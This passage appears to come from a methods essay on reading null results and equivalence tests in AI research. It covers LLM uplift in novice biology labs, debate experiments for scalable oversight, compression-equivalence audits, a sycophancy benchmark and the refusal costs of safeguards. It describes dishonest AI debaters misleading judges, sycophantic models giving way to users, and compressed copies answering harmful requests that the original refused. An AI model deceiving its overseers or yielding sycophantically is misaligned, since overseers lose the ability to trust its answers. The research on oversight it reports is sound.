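Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest to the actual results, with medians of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The differences between the groups were not statistically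 significant, and Parry and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about who forecasts better.

If the median forecast had been right, the trial would have had about 77% power, so it was somewhat too small even for the effect the forecasters expected.

The result clearly refutes the forecast that 27% of novices would succeed. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. But the forecast also implied a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval, so the forecasters may still have been right about how much models multiply the number of novices who succeed.

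Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, because the trial was good evidence that novices rarely succeed but poor evidence about the ratio.

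The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat with newer models, in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. That result would have raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%, and a trial of the same size would have about 97% power to detect such a difference. But they expected much lower success rates with models, 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the success rate without models stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have only about 25% power to detect the 2030 difference, so it would probably produce another null result even if the forecasters were right.

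### Lessons for the next trial

One of the people who ran the trial drew lessons from it in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disputed. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 points, policymakers can compare it with that baseline. The baseline also gives the next team a much better starting point for its power calculation.

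Timing is harder to fix, because developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The post proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quick tests used for each release are still reliable. According to the post, this works only when developers can strengthen safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

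The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the post's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The post regards the need for skilled staff as the main obstacle, since four people spent more than a year on the project. Trials with expert teams would be even harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Both problems tend to reduce power. The post also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

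### A positive result on computer-based tasks

Another study found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether models help novices with biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Participants answered questions from eight benchmarks and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Their average accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them.

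Accuracy rose about three and a half times for people with models. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

The study had only 57 participants, but its design was more efficient. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the questions, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person's results under the two conditions removes much of the variation caused by differences in skill. The more than 200 questions also gave participants many more chances to succeed than one three-part sequence. But because so few people answered most of them, the study shows more about these questions than about novices in general.

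The effects in the two studies appear to differ, although the fact that one result is significant and the other is not would not be enough to show this. The laboratory trial's odds ratio is 0.78, with an approximate interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which excludes the computer-based study's odds ratio of 4.16. The computer-based odds ratio is about five times as large, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio between them runs from 1.3 to 22.

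It makes sense that the effects differ, because in the computer-based study a model could often supply the answer itself, and a novice who copied it would do well. Models working alone frequently outscored the novices using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice, notice when it goes wrong and work out why. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

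The one exception in Zhang and colleagues' study was a long virology problem, on which people scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. They call the scores statistically similar and suggest that models helped little because everyone received the key research paper. Only 15 people worked on that problem, so the null result is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

### Wrong advice and newer models

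Hong and colleagues looked into why the models did not help more. They found that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and wrote that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship". But the estimated odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship. Heavier users may also have differed in skill or had more difficulty with the task, so even a precise estimate would not have measured the effect of using a model more.

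Participants' conversations with the models provide better evidence. On the DNA task, models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis.

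*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a further analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, of the novices' conversations with the models. The analysis also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's result may therefore become less useful as models improve, even if the people using them are no more skilled.

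However, more accurate advice may not raise completion rates, and only another trial can measure whether it does. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

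## Debate as an aid to human judges: null results and later positive ones

The laboratory trial's null result was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Research on debate began with a much more precise null result, but later experiments found large benefits.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. Developers could then train models to win such debates. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Experiments can test whether debate helps judges get more answers right, and the early ones used people as both debaters and judges.

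### Two null results

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Professional writers who had read the passage wrote a short argument for each answer and chose up to three supporting quotations.

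The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story, far too little time to read it. Three people judged each question in each of three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with the quotations and arguments. The released data cover 1,472 questions, or about 4,400 judgments per condition.

The paper reports accuracy separately for three types of question. Combined, accuracy is about 67% with the story alone, 73% with quotations, and 71% with quotations and arguments. The exact mix of question types isn't published, but adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points whatever the mix.

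Parrish and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but we can estimate one from the sample size. The standard error of the difference would be just under 1 point if all the judgments were independent, but each worker made about 23 judgments per condition and each question appeared three times. Doubling the variance to allow for this repetition raises the standard error to about 1.4 points. Doubling is probably enough, because a worker's accuracy in one condition only weakly predicted their accuracy in another. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the arguments then runs from about −5 points to 0. Even if the repetition quadrupled the variance, the upper limit would be only about +1 point.

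The quotations also served as a check that the experiment could detect a benefit, since they raised accuracy by about 6 points with the same pool of workers. The judges were therefore paying enough attention to benefit from useful help, and an accuracy of 73% still left plenty of room for the arguments to improve it.

One objection was that the two sides never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, and the incentives initially favored answering only if they were at least 60% sure.

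Judges were correct 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. When a new payment scheme made answering worthwhile only at 75% confidence or higher, judges were right on 82% to 83% of the questions they answered, with or without arguments.

This null result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of questions or judgments. One of its test statistics implies that the analysis included 13 judges. If each made 50 judgments with arguments and 50 without, and the true benefit varied between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, the confidence interval for the benefit would run from about −9 to +3 points. With only 20 judgments in each condition, its upper end would be about +6. So the second study probably rules out a 10-point benefit but may not rule out a 5-point one.

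### The positive results

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same dataset but didn't let judges see the story at all. Judges saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. They could question the debaters and extend the debate for as long as they liked, for a small deduction from their score. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team.

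The comparison condition was "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Allowing for differences between judges raised the p-value to 0.049. The interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points, so this is much weaker evidence than the null result it seems to overturn. The consultancies also began months after the debates, when the mix of participants had changed.

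When the comparison was repeated with GPT-4 as the expert, judges were 78% accurate in 87 debates and 80% accurate in 76 consultancies. This null result is compatible with debate doing anything from lowering accuracy by 15 points to raising it by 10.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result with AI debaters. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions, again without seeing the story. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Doubling the variance to account for repeated judges and questions gives an interval of about 3 to 17 points for this 10-point difference. In a separate test on 24 other questions, people who saw only the question and the two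 answers were right 60% of the time.

| Experiment | Accuracy with debate | Comparison condition | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one turn | 71% | Story and quotations, 73% | −3 points | −5 to 0 |
| Parrish, two turns | 72% | Story and quotations, 75% | −3 points | −9 to +3 (assumed sample) |
| Michael, human debaters | 84% | Human consultant, 74% | +10 points | 0 to +21 |
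| Michael, GPT-4 debaters | 78% | GPT-4 consultant, 80% | −2 points | −15 to +10 |
| Khan, AI debaters | 88% | AI consultant, 78% | +10 points | +3 to +17 |
| Khan, AI debaters | 88% | No help, 60% | +28 points | +16 to +40 |

The last interval assumes a standard error of 6 points, mainly because there were so few questions in the no-help test.

### Was the first experiment too small?

Low power doesn't explain the null result in the single-turn experiment, although it is usually suspected when positive results follow a null one. The experiment had several times as many judgments as either of the later ones, and its interval excludes a benefit one-fifth the size of those found later.

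Low power is a better explanation for the null result with GPT-4 debaters. In their first pilot, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 without selecting the most persuasive arguments. Debate still beat consultancy, as it did in every later pilot that compared the two. Accuracy with debate was between 86% and 92% in all of these pilots. The two teams used different prompts and judges, but the experiment with the null result was smaller and could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

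### What debate was compared with

The early and later experiments compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues gave quotations to both groups, so they measured only what the arguments added. If the quotations count as part of the debate, the fair comparison is with the story alone, and the quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by about 3 points over that baseline.

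Some evidence from the later work suggests that quotations matter more than arguments. Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. It did best with quotations alone, because the arguments helped the dishonest debater. Most of the human judges who answered a survey also said they relied mainly on quotations. Some of the 28-point gain over judging without help may therefore come from seeing parts of the story. That gain is consistent with the finding that arguments add nothing once a judge has the evidence.

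In the consultancy baseline, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and dishonest human consultants fooled Michael and colleagues' judges 40% of the time. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, that shows that an opponent protects them from being misled, but not that they do better than they would with the evidence and no advocates.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared several of these baselines, using AI models as judges and 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It also beat direct answering when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could see, except with the weakest judge. Judges did better still when they could read the text themselves and answered without a debate.

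On the tasks with no hidden text, debate improved one weaker judge's accuracy compared with answering directly (p = 0.037), had no significant effect on another's (p = 0.1), and lowered the accuracy of a judge that was the same model as the debaters. These tasks had 640 questions in total. If debate changed the judge's verdict on 30% of them, the minimum detectable effect was about 6 percentage points. It was about 14 points for the single task with images, so the null result there (p = 0.11) is weak evidence that debate had no effect.

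Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it believed, which was correct 84% to 88% of the time on the text tasks. In this setup, judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate on tasks with a hidden text. But judges who saw a debate were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer.

That kind of "open" consultancy is closer to how people use AI now, and it is hard to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who got extra help did no better overall than people who only consulted a model. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

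### Longer debates and better debaters

Michael and colleagues suggest three differences in protocol that might explain why their debates worked. The debates had no fixed length, the judges could ask questions, and the judges couldn't see the story.

The second difference probably contributed little. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge, and human accuracy was identical in both. With roughly 240 judgments in each version, this result excludes a contribution of more than about 6 percentage points, or 8 if the repeated judgments double the variance.

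The evidence on debate length also points to a small effect, but most of it comes from AI judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. The same study suggests that what debaters are trained to do matters more than the format. It compared one-turn debates with "double consultancy", in which a model trained as a consultant argues for each answer independently and the judge sees both arguments, just as in a one-turn debate. The two were equally useful at the start of training, but debate was more useful by halfway through.

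Stronger debaters may be part of the explanation too. When Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates between two weaker models, the judges were less accurate than in any of their experiments with GPT-4, although the questions differed. Kenton and colleagues found the same trend with AI judges, but the effect was small.

It is less clear that this explains the early null results. The writers in those experiments were professionals who could earn bonuses for persuading judges, and raters gave the arguments in the two-turn study more than 7 out of 10 on average. Michael and colleagues' results also don't show that debate needs skilled debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 12 points larger with human debaters than with GPT-4, but the interval for that difference runs from −4 to +29.

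Of the three differences, the judges' lack of access to the story has the best support. Debate helped most when judges had no other way to see the evidence, and Kenton and colleagues found this pattern within a single study. However, their judges were AI models, and no human experiment in the table varied access to the story while holding everything else fixed.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see the story or not, and to get quotations alone or quotations with arguments. It would measure how much the benefit of arguments changes when the story is hidden. Detecting a 10-point change with 80% power would take nearly 600 independent judgments in each of the four groups, and more if each person made several judgments.

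### The newest experiments

Much of the evidence above uses AI judges as substitutes for people, which may be a mistake. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records what judges believe before a debate, then counts how many switch to the right answer and how many switch to the wrong one. A judge who starts with the right answer and keeps it therefore doesn't count as a success for debate. If the finding in the paper's title holds up, null results with weak AI judges are weaker evidence about people than researchers had hoped.

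*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, where judges had strong prior beliefs, unlike the fiction questions, on which judges usually began near 50–50. People judged 70.1% of the claims correctly with debate, and AI judges given human-like profiles judged 78.5% correctly. The gap between these figures is a difference between kinds of judge, so it doesn't measure how much debate helped.

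*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to the original proposal. It uses debate to help a weaker AI judge decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward, and developers would use those rewards in training.

### From one version to the whole approach

The single-turn experiment is good evidence that short, independent arguments don't help people who already have quotations and 90 seconds with the story. Concluding that debate doesn't work also requires a reason to think this version would have worked if any version did.

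The evidence ratio can include that extra step. Let *r* be the evidence ratio for the version tested, and let *s* be the probability that this version would help if debate is a sound approach. Assume that no version helps if the approach is unsound. The evidence ratio for the approach as a whole is then

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *r*

A very large experiment can bring *r* close to zero, but it can't bring the whole expression below 1 − *s*. For someone who starts at even odds on debate, a perfect null result lowers the probability to 33% if *s* is 0.5, to 9% if *s* is 0.9, and only to 44% if *s* is 0.2. Recruiting more judges doesn't help determine *s*, which requires an argument about how the method is supposed to work.

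There were good reasons to keep *s* well below 1 here. In theory, debate works because debaters expose each other's lies, but in the first experiment they couldn't reply to each other. The second experiment let them reply, which should have raised *s*. Judges in both experiments could look at the story, though, so the two null results may have shared a cause and shouldn't count as independent evidence against debate.

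Parrish and colleagues were appropriately cautious in the first paper, writing that their study "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. In the abstract of the second, they concluded that debate "is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions. That conclusion was too strong even for reading comprehension, because debate later helped judges on questions from the same dataset.

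Positive results need to be interpreted with the same care. Michael's and Khan's experiments show that debate can help when the judge lacks a text and a computer can verify quotations from it. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Supervising a model that reasons better than its judge is a harder problem. On the tasks closest to it, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no benefit over letting the judge answer alone.

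## Showing that an effect is negligible: equivalence tests

Almost all the null results so far came from tests designed to find a difference. When a test found none, readers had to work out from its power or its interval what it had ruled out. Researchers who want to claim that an effect is negligible can test that claim directly with an equivalence test, in which they must reject the null hypothesis that the effect is large enough to matter. An experiment that is too small will usually fail to reject it, so researchers hoping to report "no difference" have much less incentive to run a small experiment.

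### Two one-sided tests

The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). Suppose a developer has made a cheaper version of a model and wants to show that it is as accurate as the original.

1. Before collecting data, the developer declares a margin, the largest difference that will still count as negligible. Here it is 3 percentage points in either direction.
2. The developer tests the hypothesis that the cheaper version is worse by 3 points or more, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.
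3. The developer tests the hypothesis that it is better by 3 points or more in the same way.
4. If both tests reject, the developer can claim that the true difference is smaller than 3 points.

Suppose the cheaper version scores 0.8 points lower on 1,060 questions, with a standard error of 1.02 points. The estimate is 2.2 points above the lower edge of the margin, or 2.15 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.016. It is 3.8 points below the upper edge, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001. Both are under 5%, so the two versions are equivalent within 3 points. Researchers report the larger p-value as the result of the whole procedure.

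The developer can reach the same answer faster with a confidence interval. They compute a 90% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and accept equivalence if all of it lies inside the margin. Here it runs from −2.5 to +0.9. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate at its own edge of the margin. The two tests need no Bonferroni correction, because the developer has to pass both and the true difference can't be beyond both edges at once.

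Often only one direction matters. The developer wouldn't mind if the cheaper version were better, so they could skip step 3 and test only whether it is worse by 3 points or more. This is called a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use it to show that a cheaper or safer drug works about as well as the standard one.

### How many questions equivalence takes

For a margin *m* and no true difference, an equivalence test with 80% power needs

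*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance / *m*²

The variance is for the paired difference on one question, which was 1/9 in Miller's example. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 in the earlier formulas because chance can push the estimate too close to either edge. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, the risk at each edge can be only 10%. A non-inferiority test has only one edge, so its formula still uses 0.84.

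| Aim, with 80% power | Questions for 3 points | Questions for 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Show equivalence within the margin | about 1,060 | about 9,500 |
| Show non-inferiority within the margin | about 760 | about 6,900 |
| Detect a true difference of that size | about 970 | about 8,700 |

Showing that a difference is smaller than 3 points takes about as much data as detecting a difference of 3 points. Equivalence tests have a reputation for needing a lot of data mainly because people want small margins.

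These figures assume that the true difference is exactly zero. If the cheaper version is really 1 point worse, it is only 2 points inside the 3-point margin, and the equivalence test needs about 1,720 questions. If it is really 3 points worse, the test will pass at most 5% of the time, however many questions the developer uses.

### Four possible outcomes

Researchers can run an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test on the same data. The two tests together have four possible outcomes, shown here for a margin of 3 points.

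| Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval | Excludes zero? | 90% interval | Inside ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | −4.0 | −6.0 to −2.0 | Yes | −5.6 to −2.4 | No |
| Equivalent | −0.5 | −2.5 to +1.5 | No | −2.1 to +1.1 | Yes |
| Both | −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes | −2.3 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Undecided | −1.5 | −5.4 to +2.4 | No | −4.8 to +1.8 | No |

A paper that runs only the ordinary test would report "no significant difference" for both the equivalent result and the undecided one.

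A difference can be both statistically significant and within the equivalence margin, which means that it is real but too small to matter. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models matched logic puzzles in English and Korean, with 2,400 in each language. Every model's scores in the two languages were equivalent within a 10-point margin that the researchers had set beforehand, but four of the models did significantly better in one language than in the other.

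Whether those four differences are negligible depends on the margin, and 10 points is wide. The three frontier models in the study scored between 75.8% and 83.4% on the English puzzles, so a model's scores in the two languages could count as "equivalent" while differing by more than the 7.6 points between the best and worst of those models.

### Claims that compression is nearly lossless

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, a process called quantization. The compressed copy is cheaper to run, and its makers usually describe the loss of quality as negligible, which is an equivalence claim. This claim matters for safety because tests of the original model apply to the copy only if the two behave alike.

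In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet his inclusion rule, leaving 16. None of the 16 sources had declared a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards. One vendor noted that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact" without stating one.

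None of the sources released question-by-question results for the tasks its claim covered, so outsiders couldn't run a paired test. Five claims could not be assessed numerically at all, including two from well-known releases whose main evidence was a chart with no readable numbers.

Singh checked the other 11 against a margin of 2 points. The variance of a paired difference is close to the share of questions on which the two models disagree. No source had reported that share, so he estimated it from 1,707 public comparisons, each between a model and its compressed copy on one task. He used the estimate to calculate the number of questions required for each benchmark. The last column here is recalculated.

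| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Questions needed, according to Singh | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

The columns differ because Singh uses 0.84 in the formula where an equivalence test needs 1.28, so his numbers give about 60% power instead of 80%. They also led him to write that detecting a difference takes more questions than certifying equivalence at the same margin, when it takes slightly fewer. His numbers are correct for a non-inferiority test, though, which would be enough for most people choosing a compressed model.

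The mistake affects one verdict in the audit. Under either formula, ten of the 11 claims rested on far more questions than they needed. The other claim came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, and rested on 1,838 questions. Singh put the requirement at 2,010, with a range of 1,364 to 4,328 depending on how often the models disagreed, and reasonably declined to call the test too small. With the correct formula, the range is about 1,890 to 6,000, so the test was too small to show equivalence at any point in the range, though only slightly at the low end.

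The audit found that the reporting was much worse than the testing. Most evaluations were large enough to support a claim of equivalence within 2 points, but nobody had made that claim in a form that readers could check.

Most of the public comparisons were inconclusive. Singh reports how many were equivalent within 2 points, how many differed significantly and how many were neither. The rest of this table follows from those counts.

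| Outcome | Older community models | Newer models from one vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 363 | 16 |
| Equivalent | 60 | 50 |
| Both | 8 | 3 |
| Undecided | 967 | 240 |
| Total | 1,398 | 309 |

About 70% of the comparisons were undecided. The newer copies disagreed with their originals about a third as often, but 78% of their results were undecided. Many of these comparisons used only a few hundred questions, because each covered a single subject within a larger benchmark.

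### The same score from different answers

Two models can have equivalent scores and still behave differently. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, compression changed 17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

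This may not matter much for a benchmark score, but it matters more if the questions are harmful requests and a user needs only one of them to work. A compressed model could refuse exactly as often as the original and still answer dangerous questions that the original refused. An equivalence test on the refusal rate can't detect this, so Singh asks authors to report how many individual results changed as well as the average difference.

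Equivalence is also harder to show when the results differ on many questions. Singh compared GPTQ with another compression method, AWQ, on 1,000 GSM8K questions. For one of the models, the two methods' average scores were 0.58 points apart, but the results differed on 17.7% of the questions. At that rate, a single comparison on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.33 points and a 90% interval of about ±2.2 points, so it could not have shown equivalence within 2 points even if the two methods had scored exactly the same. The test would have needed about 3,800 questions for 80% power.

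### A confirmed null in a sycophancy benchmark

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way when a user disagrees with it, even if the model was right. The SycEval benchmark measures this by objecting to a model's answers and counting how often it changes them. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval and suspected that details of the wording were affecting the results. Some of those details might turn out not to matter, so they decided to support each null result with an equivalence test against a bound fixed in advance, or with a Bayes factor, and never with a p-value above 0.05 alone.

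SycEval puts an instruction about the format of the answer in the user's objection. Gupta and colleagues moved it into the original question. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the rate of giving way by 5.1 points across 191 questions. On Qwen3-4B, the rate rose by 0.7 points across 196 questions, and the result passed the equivalence test. They write that the test "confirms no effect", which is slightly too strong, because it confirms only that any average effect on these questions is smaller than their bound.

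Another comparison shows why they needed the rule. They varied only whether the objection came before or after the model's answer. For Qwen3-4B the difference was 5.7 points, which was also not significant. Classifying results by p-values would have put 0.7 and 5.7 in the same category, although 5.7 points is larger than the effect they did find in Llama.

An equivalence test can also pass because the outcome had no room to change, as in Galanis's easy markets. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Qwen3-4B never gave way in two of the conditions, so those two are equivalent within any margin. Gupta and colleagues point out that in the version where they confirmed the null, the model gave way 35.6% of the time without the instruction, so the rate could have risen or fallen.

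### What a Bayes factor adds

A Bayes factor is an evidence ratio that uses a range of possible effects instead of a single effect size. It is the probability of the data if there is exactly no effect, divided by the average probability of the data across that range. The researcher has to choose the range, and the choice can change the result a lot.

The safeguard experiment had 330 prompts per arm, and the models gave 66 unsafe answers without the safeguard and 63 with it. We assume the possible effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

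| Standard deviation of the possible effects | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.8 |
| 10 points | 3.3 |
| 20 points | 6.3 |

The data are the same in every row. A researcher who considers larger effects plausible gets stronger support for no effect, because large effects make up more of the range and the data count heavily against them. A Bayes factor for a null result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range used to calculate it.

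The equivalence test requires a margin instead of such a range. For the same experiment, the 90% interval runs from about 4 points worse to 6 points better, so the result would pass the test with a margin of about 6 points but fail with a margin of 5.

The two methods can disagree because they test different hypotheses. If a safeguard truly lowers the rate of unsafe answers by 0.2 points, a large enough experiment will give a Bayes factor against exactly zero effect and also pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin. Somebody deciding whether to use the safeguard needs the equivalence test, though a theorist who wants to know whether two things are connected at all may prefer the Bayes factor. Gupta and colleagues adopted a rule that accepts either method, which gives a null result two chances to pass. Naming one method in advance for each comparison would be stricter.

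### Does a safeguard cost users nothing?

Developers often claim that a safeguard has no real downside for ordinary users. In 2025 Anthropic reported on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with dangerous tasks. With the filters, the system refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary user traffic, an increase that Anthropic described as not statistically significant.

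The natural test here is non-inferiority, since only a rise in refusals would be a harm. Even without the raw data, the two reported facts limit which margins the result can meet. If a rise of 0.38 points was not significant at the 5% level, its standard error was at least 0.19 points. The upper end of the 90% interval is then at least 0.38 + 1.645 × 0.19, or about 0.7 points. The result therefore can't rule out a rise of 0.5 points, or 5,000 extra refusals per million conversations.

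The upper end is above 0.7 by an amount that depends on the sample size and on how often the system refused without the filters. Suppose each arm had 5,000 conversations. If the system refused 2% of conversations without the filters, the interval would run from −0.1 to +0.9 points and the filters would meet a 1-point margin. If it refused 5%, the upper end would be 1.1 points, which exceeds the margin.

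The lack of significance is also a poor reason to think the rise might be zero, because a filter can only add refusals. Researchers can therefore count blocked conversations instead of comparing two noisy totals. If the filters blocked 19 of 5,000 conversations that the model would otherwise have answered, the estimated rise would again be 0.38 points. But the 90% Wilson interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.55 points, which excludes zero and falls within a margin of 0.6 points.

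Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or 1 in 2,000, for the successor to these filters, published in 2026. A rate that low makes a much stricter margin realistic. If the true rate is 0.05%, a developer needs about 20,000 independent conversations to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.1%. A company with millions of users can easily collect that many.

### Who chooses the margin, and when

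The obvious objection to equivalence tests is that the margin is arbitrary, and a researcher can make almost any two things equivalent by choosing a wide enough one. For example, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares five designs for a router, the part of a model that decides which of its sub-networks process each piece of text. It compares them on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Five of the ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with margins of 0.03 and 0.05.

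The study also included a different kind of router to check that its measurements could detect a real difference. This router's loss was 0.033 lower than the best of the five, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041. That interval is inside the 0.05 margin, so at this margin, the widest used, the different router also counts as equivalent. The study's conclusion is more convincing at the 0.03 margin, where this router fails the equivalence test.

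Some researchers give reasons for their margins, and the reasons vary in quality. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree with one another by more than that. This ties the margin to a difference that people can reliably notice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points for differences among eight similar models, because the gap between them and another group was 30 to 48 points. That shows that 5 points is small compared with the gap between the groups, but not that it is too small to affect anyone. The paper also repeats the test at 3 and 7 points, so readers with other standards can see how much the result depends on the margin.

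The best reason for choosing a particular margin comes from the decision that the test will inform. A developer who would withdraw a safeguard if it caused 1 extra refusal in 200 has a margin of 0.5 percentage points, whatever the data look like. The margin for a single safeguard also has to allow for the others, because five filters that each pass a test with a 1-point margin could together raise refusals by nearly 5 points.

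When the margin is chosen matters as much as its size, because a researcher who has seen the results can pick a margin just wide enough to contain them. Singh made a related mistake in his own audit. For a while he treated the largest loss each source reported as that source's own margin, which made four or five of the claims look undertested. He withdrew that analysis because a measured loss is a result, not a standard anyone had adopted. When he returned to the 2-point margin he had registered, only the GPTQ paper fell below the requirement.

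Researchers already protect other choices from this problem. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) change how often models make harmful use of software tools by shifting the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They choose the strength of the shift on one set of scenarios and measure its effect on another, so they can't pick a strength to suit the final test. They also want the shift to preserve legitimate tool use. Showing that it does requires a margin for how much change counts as negligible, and fixing that margin before the final test would protect the claim in the same way.

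If nobody declared a margin beforehand, researchers can report the tightest margin the data support, which is the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for its null results, calling the numbers "exclusion bounds" and warning that they are not declarations of equivalence. In one replication with 33 observations, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations and the bound was 0.43. The study calls that result inconclusive, since most people would not ignore an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Calculating the bound afterwards is not a problem, because readers can compare it with whatever effect size matters to them.

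### A very tight bound

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports an unusually tight bound. He ran eight open models on ordinary benchmark questions, altering their internal computation in some runs but not others, and then asked them whether anything had changed. His measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a model's report indicates a change more strongly after an altered run than after an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

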